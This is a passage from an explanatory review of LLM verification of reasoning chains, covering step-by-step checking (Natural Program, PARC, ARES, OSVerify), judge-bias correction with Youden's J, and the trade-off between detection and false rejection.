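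Applying the same push to every solution also made the model reject more valid ones. The model did better when a small additional program first read its internal activity, estimated whether the solution was right, and chose the direction of the push. This suggests that the activity contains information about correctness that the verdict doesn't reflect. But the program learned from labelled examples how to extract that information, and the model may be unable to use it on its own.

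A checker's reasons for rejecting an answer are also evidence of whether it can detect errors. Chen and colleagues had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. In 98% of correct rejections, the model named the broken requirement, so the models were not catching errors just by rejecting a lot of recommendations. ChatGPT's 12 correct rejections may have been lucky. If most of them pointed to the faulty step, that would be better evidence than the count alone that ChatGPT can tell correct reasoning from faulty reasoning.

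### Correcting the scores of a biased checker

When people use a language model to estimate how many chains in a large collection are valid, they often report the share that it accepts. That share is wrong in a predictable way, so one can correct it if one knows the two rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

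estimated share valid = (share accepted + detection rate − 1) / (pass rate + detection rate − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. The formula follows because the accepted chains include both valid chains, accepted at the pass rate, and flawed chains that the checker missed.

Suppose a checker has a pass rate of 90% and a detection rate of 70%, and accepts 660 of 1,000 new chains. The corrected estimate of the share of valid chains is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%. This matches the count, because if 600 chains are valid, the checker accepts 540 of them and 120 of the 400 flawed ones, for a total of 660.

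The two rates have to be estimated from a calibration set, a smaller collection of chains that people have labelled. If this set contains 100 valid and 100 flawed chains, the 95% interval around the 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, and most of that width comes from the calibration set. People could instead have labelled 200 of the new chains and ignored the checker. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, a checker with two equal rates needs both to reach about 85% before the correction can beat this alternative, even with unlimited new chains.

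Even when a checker usually agrees with people, its scores still need correction. Thakur and colleagues found judges that agreed with human graders on more than 90% of answers but still gave models scores over 10 points away from the human ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a related risk with ratings on a scale, where uncorrected scores can produce many false findings even when agreement is at a level researchers call "almost perfect".

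The correction becomes unreliable when the pass rate and the detection rate add up to about 100%, as ChatGPT's did. With its GSM8K rates, the denominator is 0.02. The checker would accept 96% of a collection with no valid chains and 98% of a collection with only valid chains, so a difference of two percentage points in the acceptance rate covers every estimate from 0% to 100% valid. If it accepted 970 chains out of 1,000, the estimate would be 50% valid. If it accepted 975, the estimate would be 75%, even though chance alone can easily produce a difference of five chains.

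The estimate is even more sensitive to the calibration results. If ChatGPT had caught three of the 50 flawed chains instead of two, the estimate for 970 acceptances would also be 75%. If it had caught one, the denominator would be zero and there would be no estimate.

The correction can mislead even with a good checker if the checker's rates on the new chains differ from those on the calibration set. This can happen when the new errors are harder to spot, but a different share of valid chains doesn't cause the problem. Suppose the same checker's detection rate drops from 70% to 50% on the new chains, of which 60% are still valid. It now accepts 74% of the chains, and the formula, still using the old detection rate, estimates that 73% are valid instead of 60%. Someone has to label some of the new chains to find the mistake, because the verdicts alone don't reveal it.

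## What changes when each step is checked on its own?

Ling and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT approved flawed chains of reasoning because most of what it read was irrelevant to any one step. They designed a format called Natural Program, which lets a checker judge each step using only the premises that step needs.

### How Natural Program works

In Natural Program, the model that writes the chain numbers the facts in the question, then its own steps, and cites the statements that each step uses. The reader of an ordinary chain has to work out which earlier statements a step relies on.

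ChatGPT learned the format from a worked example in the prompt. In the example for word problems, Alice buys five apples at $2 each with 50% off, then sells two to friends for $1. The question is how much she spent, net of the sales.

| No. | Cites | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Alice gets five apples |
| 2 | – | Apples are $2 each, with 50% off |
| 3 | – | She sells two of the five for $1 |
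| 4 | – | The question: how much is she out? |
| 5 | 2 | One apple costs $2 × 0.50 = $1 |
| 6 | 1, 5 | Five apples cost $1 × 5 = $5 |
| 7 | 3 | The sale brings in $1 |
| 8 | 6, 7 | She is out $5 − $1 = $4 |
| 9 | 4, 8 | The answer to the question is $4 |

To check statement 6, a program copies statements 1 and 5, adds statement 6, and asks ChatGPT to double-check the reasoning and end with "yes" or "no". The prompt leaves out the sale to the friends and the original question.

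The checking prompt also contains a worked example with three checks: finding the source of every number in the step (grounding), judging whether the logic is right (reasoning), and redoing the arithmetic (calculation). If any check fails, the verdict is "no". The step in the example fails all three, since it uses numbers that have no source, does work the question doesn't need, and simplifies 5 + x + 2x to 5 + 4x. Like the lollipop prompt, this one contains a slip. The sample review accepts 5 as the number of apples in the premises, where Alice has 2.

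ChatGPT judges each step three times, and the majority decides. A chain passes only if every step passes. Checking Alice's five steps this way takes 15 requests, while checking the whole chain at once takes one. To answer a question, Ling and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten chains, discarded those that failed the check, and took the most common answer among the rest.

Repeated voting contributed little. In a separate test on AddSub, the pass rate rose from 86% with one vote per step to 90% with three and 92% with ten, while the detection rate stayed at 38% with three votes and rose to 40% with ten. Voting evens out the randomness in ChatGPT's replies, but if ChatGPT accepts a flawed step most of the time, the majority will accept it too.

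### More errors caught, more valid chains rejected

The table compares the step-by-step check with the two-shot whole-chain check.

| Dataset | Pass rate, whole chain | Pass rate, by step | Detection rate, whole chain | Detection rate, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98% | 84% | 2% | 84% |
| AQuA | 96% | 72% | 4% | 62% |
| MATH | 100% | 70% | 0% | 76% |
| AddSub | 92% | 95% | 6% | 40% |
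| Date | 100% | 90% | 26% | 56% |
| Last Letters | 96% | 96% | 6% | 6% |
| Overall | 97% | 85% | 7% | 54% |

Overall accuracy rose from 52% to 69% when each step was checked on its own. It improved most on GSM8K, from 50% to 84%, and did not improve on Last Letters, where each step depends on all the earlier ones.

However, the whole-chain check used ordinary chains, while the step-by-step check used chains in the Natural Program format. Their prompts also had different worked examples.

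The two rows of flawed material may not both contain chains. Ling and colleagues describe a set-up with 50 flawed chains per dataset, but in the caption of the results they give 50 valid chains and 50 flawed *steps*. If the caption is right, 54% is the chance that ChatGPT rejects a single flawed step. It would reject flawed chains more often than that, because a chain can contain several flawed steps, and because an unfounded objection to a valid step also causes the chain to be rejected. The 95% pass rate on AddSub can't be an exact result for 50 chains, since each chain counts for two percentage points, so it must come from a different number of items or from rounding.

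### Why the final answers did not improve

Checking each step made final answers slightly less accurate. On Last Letters, for example, writing the reasoning in Natural Program raised accuracy from 81.6% to 93.0%, but discarding the chains that failed the check then lowered it to 92.6%.

Ling and colleagues looked into this on GSM8K. On 91.6% of the problems, the right answer and the most popular wrong one were more than two votes apart, so discarding a few chains was unlikely to change the outcome. On the other 8.4%, where the vote was close, 49.4% of the chains had the right answer. The check discarded 46.2% of the chains with the right answer but only 40.6% of those with a wrong one, so the right answer's share of the vote fell from 49.4% to about 47%.

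Of the discarded chains that reached the right answer, 76.3% did contain incorrect reasoning. Discarding those chains helps someone who wants sound reasoning, but it removes correct votes when the final answer is chosen by vote.

The same figures imply that the check caught about 75% of the flawed chains that reached the right answer, but 41% of the chains that reached a wrong one. This is odd, because one would expect errors that lead to a wrong answer to be easier to catch.

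A likely reason is that Natural Program creates a new kind of mistake, the wrong citation. In the rainfall problem, ChatGPT correctly computed 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but it cited only the fact that April had 0.35 inches less than March and left out March's 0.81 inches. The checker then rejected the step because 0.81 had no source. Such a mistake doesn't change the answer and is easy to see in a single step.

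Checking each step on its own can, however, miss a misreading of the question. In the problem about Melanie's coins, ChatGPT took "pennies" to mean an amount of money, so its first step converted her 10 quarters into 250 pennies and added the 17 she already had, for a total of 267. Under that reading, the step follows from the premise it cites, and the later steps follow from it. The only fault is that the chain answers a different question, which the checker isn't asked to look for.

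In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) call these mistakes errors of interpretation, as opposed to errors of derivation. Their system, also called Theoria, has a separate judge compare the starting list of facts with the problem. They acknowledge that the judge can still miss a subtle misreading, such as reading "at most" as "at least".

### More chances to object

A checker that judges every step has many chances to reject a correct one. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, the premises are that Derrick makes 120 doughnuts a day and sells them for $2 each, and the step multiplies the two numbers to get $240. ChatGPT marked the logic and the multiplication as correct, but it wrongly marked the number 120 as missing from the given information, so the step failed.

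Under the conjunction rule, a chain passes only if every step passes, so the chance of wrongly rejecting a valid chain grows with its length. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, and its mistakes are independent, a valid chain of ten steps passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Valid steps wrongly rejected | 5-step chain passes | 10-step chain passes | 20-step chain passes |
|---|---|---|---|
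| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The same false alarms raise the detection rate, so a higher rate doesn't prove better judgement. A checker that can't recognise errors and rejects 5% of steps at random would reject 40% of flawed ten-step chains, compared with ChatGPT's 7%, but it would also reject 40% of valid ones.

ChatGPT was better at telling valid reasoning from flawed reasoning when it checked each step on its own. On whole chains, its pass rate of 97% and detection rate of 7% give a d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, of about 0.4. On single steps, its pass rate of 85% and detection rate of 54% give a d′ of about 1.1. If checking by step had only made ChatGPT more likely to object, d′ would have stayed at 0.4, and the detection rate at that 85% pass rate would have been about 26%. If the flawed items were single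 steps, extra chances to object could not have helped ChatGPT catch them either. Some of the gain may still come from the difference in material.

Majority voting removes some false alarms, but not all. If a checker objects to a valid step 5% of the time at random, at least two of three votes will be objections only 0.7% of the time, and a valid ten-step chain will pass 93% of the time. ChatGPT's false alarms were less random. On AddSub, three independent votes would have raised the pass rate from 86% to about 95% or more, but it rose only to 90%, evidently because some valid steps drew the same objection repeatedly.

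According to the theoretical paper *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a true claim has to survive every round of checking, so each local check may need to be more reliable than a single check of the whole. Dividing a fixed amount of effort among many checks helps only if the small tasks are easier by enough to make up for the smaller effort each one gets.

### The BIG-Bench Mistake experiment

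An early test on other models showed both effects. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of 2,186 chains of reasoning written by Google's PaLM 2. The chains cover five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, deducing an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and completing sequences of brackets.

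The mistakes are easy to see. In one chain, PaLM 2 is sorting four words and leaves out "hypochlorite" when it merges two partial lists. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the bracket task, a program did most of the marking.

The checkers had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none. Tyen and colleagues prompted them in three ways, each time with three worked examples:

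- The model reads the whole chain and gives the position of the first mistake.
- The model answers yes or no for each step, after reading the chain up to that point.
- The model does the same but writes out its reasoning before each yes or no.

GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, had an overall accuracy of 39.8% when it checked whole chains at once and 52.9% when it answered yes or no for each step. When it wrote out its reasoning for each step, its accuracy fell to 43.4%.

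These figures favour a checker that often reports errors, because the researchers deliberately chose chains so that 85% in each task had wrong answers. The results look different when valid and flawed chains are considered separately. The table averages GPT-4's rates over the five tasks, weighting each task equally.

| | Whole chain | Yes or no per step | Reasoning per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid chains passed | 84% | 78% | 36% |
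| Flawed chains with the first mistake located | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 64% | 40% |

On a balanced test, the advantage of the simple step-by-step check would shrink from 13 points to about 4. This estimate is rough because one of the tasks had only six valid chains.

Tyen and colleagues think the pass rate fell because more calls and longer replies gave the model more chances to find fault. The bracket task fits this explanation well. Its chains were the longest, averaging 24.5 steps, and GPT-4's pass rate fell from 98% for whole chains to 79% with a yes or no per step and 14% with written reasoning. In a chain of that length, wrongly rejecting 8% of the steps is enough to lower the pass rate to 14%. But on shuffled objects, where chains had about five steps, GPT-4 located 92% of the first mistakes with written reasoning, up from 59% for whole chains, and its pass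 rate barely changed.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that Ling and colleagues tested, was as lenient with PaLM 2's chains as with its own. When it read whole chains, it passed at least 95% of the valid ones on four of the five tasks and located about 1% or fewer of the first mistakes. So misunderstandings shared by the model that writes a chain and the model that checks it can't fully explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's approvals.

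On the shuffled objects task, asking for a yes or no on each step made GPT-3.5 Turbo too strict instead of too lenient. It rejected all 40 valid chains, but still located only 2% of the first mistakes, because it flagged an error in nearly every chain and usually at the wrong step.

Once the first mistake in a chain is located, a model can rewrite the chain from there. When Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true position of its first mistake on the shuffled objects task, 44% of its wrong answers became right, compared with 20% when they gave it a random position. In simulations, the gains from rewriting exceeded the losses on most tasks once 60% to 70% of the positions were correct. GPT-4's accuracy at locating mistakes was 52.9%, below that range.

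### Does splitting improve judgement?

Checking each step separately gives a model more chances to object, which can raise the detection rate but can only lower the pass rate. If a method raises both, the extra chances cannot be the only cause. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had six models check solutions from ProcessBench one paragraph at a time, stopping at the first rejection. Each request included all the earlier paragraphs, so the method did not depend on selecting the right premises. The table shows the results on competition-style problems from MATH. A flawed solution counts as caught only if the model identifies the first wrong paragraph.

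| Model | Pass rate, whole | Pass rate, by paragraph | Errors located, whole | Errors located, by paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 81% | 24% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 91% | 40% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96% | 89% | 33% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92% | 90% | 45% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 79% | 38% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 76% | 79% | 55% | 67% |

Across three sets of problems, from school level to olympiad level, every model located more errors when it checked solutions one paragraph at a time. The pass rate for valid solutions rose in 8 of the 18 comparisons and fell in 10. Some models got better at telling valid solutions from flawed ones, but for others, more false alarms offset much of the gain. On the olympiad problems, for example, Llama's pass rate fell from 90% to 65%. Fang and colleagues took the whole-solution figures from a public leaderboard, so differences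 in set-up may account for part of the gap.

Their other experiment is better controlled. A program writes a row of four-digit numbers, adds each pair of neighbours to make the next row, and continues until one number is left. Half the time, it changes a digit in one of the sums. With two starting numbers there is only one sum, and Qwen2.5-72B did equally well with either method. With eight starting numbers there are 28 sums, and the model scored 49.5 on a combined measure of the two rates when it read them all at once and 98.1 when it checked each sum separately. The whole-chain prompt had told it to examine every equation, and its replies looked as though it had done so.

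Addition is ideal for splitting because each check is trivial and doesn't depend on the rest of the chain. With natural-language arguments, the benefit depends on the type of error. Saldivar and Slivinski had GPT-5.5 look for a planted error in 95 arguments from 15 fields, checking each argument both as a whole and step by step. Each step in their format shows what is established before and after it, with a justification for the change.

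| Planted error | Caught, whole argument | Caught, by step |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise (32) | 62.5% | 90.6% |
| Invented citation (20) | 90% | 100% |
| Arithmetic error (20) | 95% | 95% |
| Misapplied theorem (14) | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Circular reasoning (9) | 100% | 100% |
| All (95) | 83.2% | 94.7% |

Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted this pattern. A wrong sum is visible on the page in any format, but an unstated assumption is not, and a reader of prose may supply it without noticing. Listing everything that changed between two steps shows that the assumption was added without justification. The test included only 15 sound arguments, so it is much stronger evidence about detection than about false alarms.

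*Pseudo-Formalization*, another system of this kind, rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each block. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that, with eight runs per proof, the system raised 28% fewer false objections to steps than the baseline checker and found every real error in more proofs. Splitting a proof need not increase false objections if each part contains what the checker needs to understand it.

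Holding the pass rate fixed is the most direct way to separate judgement from readiness to object. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematical proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, allowing a checker to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. For comparison, they had a model read each whole proof 16 times and rejected the proof if the share of rejections reached a threshold. More readings helped only up to a point.

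Their own method, OSVerify, separates looking for errors from confirming them. The model searches each half and quarter of the proof for possible errors, with the full proof still in view. It then judges each suspected error 16 times, voting on whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof fails if enough votes confirm any one error, so an objection like the one about the 120 doughnuts would need that many votes to count.

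OSVerify raised the detection rate of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 38% to 70% on Putnam competition problems and from 36% to 58% on research-level problems. Both methods had the same 5% limit on false rejections, so the gain shows that the model better distinguished flawed proofs from correct ones. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test proofs themselves, so the exact rates might not hold on new proofs.

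The checker's mistakes still compounded when each step was checked on its own, because one confirmed error was enough to reject a proof. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections on the Putnam problems, OSVerify caught no flawed proofs, because any threshold that rejected flawed proofs also rejected some valid ones. Training the model to distinguish serious errors from trivial or imaginary ones raised detection to 86% under the same rule.

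### The cost of releasing only certified answers

Some systems release an answer only if every step passes its check, and otherwise decline to answer. Their users care about coverage (the share of attempts that end in an answer) and precision (the share of released answers that are right).

Theoria checks each step on its own. On 185 questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, it released 105 answers, of which 91.4% matched the key. The model that wrote the solutions was right on 83.8% of all the questions, so the filter helped. But Saldivar and Slivinski found that a simpler filter did as well. They asked two strong models to rate their confidence in each answer as a whole and kept each model's top 105, of which 92.4% and 93.3% were right. The methods mostly failed on different questions. When only answers accepted by both Theoria and Claude Opus were released, 96.1% were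 right, and they covered 42% of the questions.

In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) measured what the same procedure costs with smaller open models. The table shows the results for their strongest combination of models.

| Questions | Right without checking | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
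| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 (first 100 problems) | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

In 300 attempts at GPQA questions, the system released 92 right answers and 13 wrong ones. Without the check, it would have released about 169 right answers and 131 wrong ones. The check removed nine in ten of the wrong answers, but also almost half of the right ones. That may be worthwhile where a wrong answer does real harm. On MATH-500, where nearly all the answers were already right, the check lowered coverage by 13 points and raised precision by less than 2.

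The check also used about eight times as much output text as one solution. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried using the same amount of text to generate eight solutions, and released an answer only if all eight agreed. This also gave 35% coverage, with a precision of 82.9%. The step-by-step check's precision was 4.8 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

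Much of the lost coverage came from formatting failures rather than from errors found in the reasoning. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems, 88 ran to completion, and 52 of those ended before any judge had seen a step because the system had failed to rewrite the solution in the required format. A common mistake was putting a fact's label where the answer belonged. When Gupta and colleagues replaced only the model that does the rewriting, coverage on GPQA rose from 14.5% to 30%. When such a system declines a problem, that is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was wrong.

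A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is right. Gupta and colleagues gave the 105 certified GPQA chains to an outside model, without the answer key, and it accepted 71 of them (67.6%), although 87.6% of the answers were right. In 25 cases it rejected the reasoning behind a right answer. Some of those rejections may be mistaken, because the outside model read a shortened version of each chain and no person reviewed its verdicts. It usually rejected a chain because of a gap, meaning a step that the argument needed but didn't support.

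## Do tangled dependencies between steps hide errors?

Ling and colleagues also suggested that ChatGPT accepted flawed chains because the deductions behind all the steps are "entangled together" in a complete chain. If they are right, a checker should catch more errors if it is given the statements each step depends on.

### The graph behind a chain

A model writes a chain of thought one step after another, but each step usually depends on a few earlier statements, some of them far back in the text, and several later steps may depend on it. Researchers draw these links as a dependency graph, in which every statement is a point and an arrow runs from each premise to the step that uses it. The arrows can't form a loop, because a step can use only earlier statements.

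*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes these arrows from the order in which the steps are written. An arrow from one step to another means that the later step needs the earlier answer, so a wrong answer passes to every step downstream of it, but not to steps that only come later in the text.

An ordinary chain of reasoning doesn't mark which earlier steps each step depends on. A model that checks the whole chain has to work out these dependencies and also judge whether each step follows. In a chain of ten steps, 45 pairs of steps could be linked. On this explanation, the model misses errors because it loses track of the dependencies while judging the steps.

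### Following one error through the apples example

In the example that taught ChatGPT the Natural Program format, Alice buys five $2 apples at half price and sells two for $1. Suppose statement 5 gives the price of one apple as $1.50 instead of the correct $1.

| No. | Uses | Sound chain | Chain with the slip | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | $2 × 0.50 = $1 | $2 × 0.50 = $1.50 | Wrong in itself |
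| 6 | 1, 5 | $1 × 5 = $5 | $1.50 × 5 = $7.50 | Accumulation error |
| 7 | 3 | The sale brings in $1 | The sale brings in $1 | Sound |
| 8 | 6, 7 | $5 − $1 = $4 | $7.50 − $1 = $6.50 | Accumulation error |
| 9 | 4, 8 | The answer is $4 | The answer is $6.50 | Accumulation error |

The error in statement 5 carries over to statements 6, 8 and 9, which are false even though each follows from its premises. Statement 7 also comes after 5 but is unaffected because it doesn't use the price of an apple.

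Under the conjunction rule, statement 5 alone is enough to reject the chain. Every accumulation error depends on an earlier ordinary error, so a checker that caught all the ordinary errors would reject every flawed chain, even if it missed every accumulation error.

Accumulation errors might still make the ordinary error harder to see, because correct calculations surround it and later steps repeat its result as if it were established. This is a conjecture, and it differs from the claim that the model loses track of the links between steps.

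A different error would test that claim better. Suppose statements 5 to 7 are right, but statement 8 reads "$10 − $1 = $9", using the price of five apples before the discount. The subtraction is correct, so the checker can find the mistake only by comparing the $10 with statement 6. That statement is two lines up in this chain, but in a long proof it might be several pages back. If tangled dependencies hide errors, this kind should be the hardest to find.

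### Adding the links to a finished chain

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models recover the graph of dependencies between steps before looking for errors. In their method, PARC, the writer produces an ordinary chain and a model then links each step to its premises, whereas the earlier Natural Program makes the writer cite premises along the way.

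PARC links each step only to its minimal premises. In the apples example, the minimal premises for statement 8 are statements 6 and 7. Statement 5 isn't included because statement 6 already accounts for its effect.

Models were fairly good at finding these links. When GPT-4o read each step with everything before it and listed the step's premises, it found 94% of them in solutions to GSM8K problems and 90% in solutions to the harder MATH problems. It also listed some premises the step didn't need, but that does less harm than leaving one out, since a step with a missing premise can't be verified. Asking about every pair of steps separately worked less well. On GSM8K solutions with right answers, GPT-4o found 99% of the premises this way, but a quarter of the links it reported were wrong, often because it counted indirect premises, such as statement 5 for statement 8.

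Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL to test whether the links help with errors. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, solve problems from four mathematics collections, then sampled about 50 solutions with a right answer and 50 with a wrong one from each collection. GPT-4o then planted errors in the right-answer solutions and adjusted the later steps to match, as in the apples table. This gave 607 chains.

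Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, supplied the reference labels for links and errors. Two authors checked 71 samples and disagreed with the link labels in 4 and the error labels in 5. Given the sample size, the true rate of wrong error labels could be between about 3% and 15%.

Of the steps that o1-preview marked as wrong, 764 were wrong in themselves and 741 were accumulation errors. The dependency graphs were not very tangled, and most chains were nearly linear in their logic. The average chain had 7.3 steps, the longest path of dependencies had an average length of 6.0, and the graphs rarely had more than two steps side by side.

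### What the links changed

In the baseline, the model received the question, all earlier steps and the step to judge. It had to label that step as correct, a mathematical error, a logical inconsistency or an accumulation error. The baseline already checked steps one at a time with full premises, so the comparison doesn't measure what happens when a model gives a single verdict on a whole chain.

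PARC splits the judgement into three parts:

1. The model sees the step alone and looks for a miscalculation.
2. The model sees the step with the question and its premises, assumes that the premises are true, and decides whether the step follows.
3. A program goes through the graph. If a step has passed but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels the step an accumulation error.

The table shows the share of steps labeled correctly in GSM8K chains with a wrong final answer. Mukherjee and colleagues merged miscalculations and logical inconsistencies into one class, here called ordinary errors.

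| Model and context | Correct steps | Ordinary errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full context | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, its own links | 94% | 55% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, o1-preview's links | 97% | 60% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full context | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, its own links | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, o1-preview's links | 90% | 75% | 56% |

Much of the largest gain, which was on accumulation errors, came from the program. Using its own links, GPT-4o caught 55% of the ordinary errors, and from these the program found 45% of the accumulation errors, a ratio of about 0.8. At the same ratio, the program would have found about 39% of the accumulation errors from the 48% of ordinary errors that GPT-4o caught in full context. On this rough estimate, tracing the graph in code accounts for 26 of the 32 percentage points gained, and the shorter context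 accounts for the rest.

The baseline prompt also made low scores likely. It told the model to consider only whether the current step was valid and to mark it correct unless it found a specific error. A model that followed those instructions would mark statement 6 of the apples chain correct, since $1.50 × 5 is $7.50, but this would be scored as a mistake under the reference label. A model that flagged statement 6 but classified the error as a logical inconsistency also got no credit. The 13% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-4o detected an error.

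The gain was smaller for ordinary errors, which matter more for the verdict on a chain. With its own links, GPT-4o caught 7 percentage points more of them but also rejected slightly more correct steps. Its d′, the measure of discrimination, stayed at about 1.7, so it may have become more likely to reject any step without getting better at telling good steps from bad. For Llama, d′ fell from about 2.1 to 1.9. With o1-preview's links, GPT-4o's d′ rose to about 2.1. This is some evidence that accurate links help, but o1-preview also supplied the error labels, and these figures come from only about 50 chains.

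Small models could do worse with the links. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on MATH fell from 60% to 55%. In solutions with a correct answer, it labelled 91% of the steps correctly with the full context but only 51% with its own links.

In full context, GPT-4o correctly labelled 75% of the steps in GSM8K chains with a planted error, but only 54% in chains with a natural one. With links, the figures were 87% and 65%. The 21-point gap in full context is about twice what the links added. Part of the gap may come from where the errors fell, because a chain with a late error contains more correct steps, which are easy to label. Mukherjee and colleagues still advise against using planted errors as a stand-in for natural ones, and that caution applies to several of the experiments below.

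Splitting a chain of reasoning into steps may help a checker more than identifying which earlier steps each one depends on. Fang and colleagues gave the checker all the earlier paragraphs of a solution and compared their results with those for PARC, which selects premises for each step. On MATH solutions, Qwen2.5-72B located 64% of the errors with all the earlier paragraphs and 54% with PARC's selected premises. It also passed slightly more valid solutions with all the earlier paragraphs. The PARC figures came from its authors' public rebuttal, so the two methods were not run side by side.

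The number-triangle test gives a stronger reason to doubt that tangled dependencies are the main problem. Each line is an addition with both numbers written out, so the checker can find an altered digit without knowing where the numbers came from. Yet when Qwen2.5-72B read everything at once, its combined score fell from 93 with six sums to 46 with fifteen. Adding lines was enough to lower the score, even though checking them didn't require tracing any dependencies.

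### Accepting a step after rejecting its premise

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) studies accumulation errors in puzzles made of abstract rules. A rule such as H3 → AZ allows anyone who has H3 to derive AZ. In one chain, a step derives SG from AZ, although no rule allows it. The next step uses a valid rule to derive C6 from the unsupported SG. A model that scored all the steps in one request gave a score of 0 to the SG step and 1 to the C6 step.

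The model had found the error and then relied on the result anyway. You et al. count the C6 step as unsound because it relies on SG, which was not validly derived. The definition Balcan et al. use allows a checker to accept the C6 step. Either way, the chain fails at the SG step.

The method that You and colleagues propose, ARES, removes bad premises as it goes. It starts with the given facts and estimates the probability that they support the first step. It then keeps the step as a premise with that probability, or else drops it, and moves on to the next. After many runs, a step's score is the average support it received:

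score of step k = average over runs of E(statements kept so far, step k)

E is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the statements imply the step. If a run drops SG, the C6 step has no support and scores low. For a chain of ten steps, 265 runs are enough to give a 90% probability that every score is within 0.1 of its true average.

On puzzle chains of up to 50 steps, ARES with GPT-4o-mini scored at least 89% on a measure that combines performance on sound and unsound steps. The alternatives, including the judge that scored the whole chain in one request, fell to between 30% and 40%. But in these puzzles You and colleagues removed one rule and counted every step that depended on it as unsound. A method that assumes each step's premises hold must therefore do worse on longer chains, even if it always catches the faulty step.

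ARES's advantage shrank on more natural material. On PRMBench, a collection of annotated solutions, ARES scored 0.640 and the whole-chain judge 0.643. With a smaller model, the whole-chain judge led, 0.675 to 0.636. On the long chains of DeltaBench, ARES scored 0.708 and the whole-chain judge only 0.381, but a simple check of each step with everything before it scored 0.699. So on DeltaBench, most of the benefit came from judging steps separately, and removing bad premises added little. You et al. explain that errors spread less in these datasets and that annotators didn't always mark the later steps those errors affected.

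### Last Letters as a test

Ling and colleagues suggest that the Last Letters task is hard to check because every step depends on all the earlier ones. ChatGPT's step-by-step check was only 51% accurate on this task, the same as its whole-chain check with two examples.

That is true only in an indirect sense. In the worked example, the task is to join the last letters of "Apple Is". One step takes "e" from "Apple", and the next takes "s" from "Is" and appends it to give "es". The second step cites its own word, the instruction to join the letters, and the string so far. With ten words, the last joining step would still need only three statements, because the string so far contains the result of all the earlier work. The dependency graph is almost a line, and it is less tangled than the one for the apples problem. If tangled dependencies were the reason checking fails, these steps should be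 among the easiest to judge.

Changing the prompt affected the verdicts far more than changing the premises did:

| Worked example in the prompt | Premises shown | Pass rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Minimal | 96% | 6% |
| One | Full | 96% | 5% |
| None | Minimal | 12% | 80% |

ChatGPT accepted nearly everything with the worked example and rejected most steps, sound or not, without it. The dependencies were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The verdicts had little relation to validity in either case, as Youden's J was 0.02 with the example and −0.08 without it.

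The worked example may have caused the approvals. Two of its three checks, grounding and calculation, are about numbers, and a step that joins letters has no numbers. The scoring rule counted "not applicable" as "yes", so a check that didn't apply could have become an approval. The paper doesn't include enough replies on this task to tell.

A small model that Ling and colleagues trained as a checker showed a similar swing. Before training, Vicuna-13B accepted 74% of the valid Last Letters items and rejected 30% of the flawed ones. After training on 2,000 verdicts about arithmetic steps from GSM8K, it accepted 12% of the valid items and rejected 96% of the flawed ones. The training had made it better at checking arithmetic, but on Last Letters it mostly made the model reject more items, whether valid or flawed.

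### Finding where an error began

Repairing a chain requires knowing which step went wrong first. Tyen and colleagues found that models could correct many chains once they were told where that step was. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that dependencies between steps make the first wrong step hard to find, because a bad step can look reasonable until its consequences appear.

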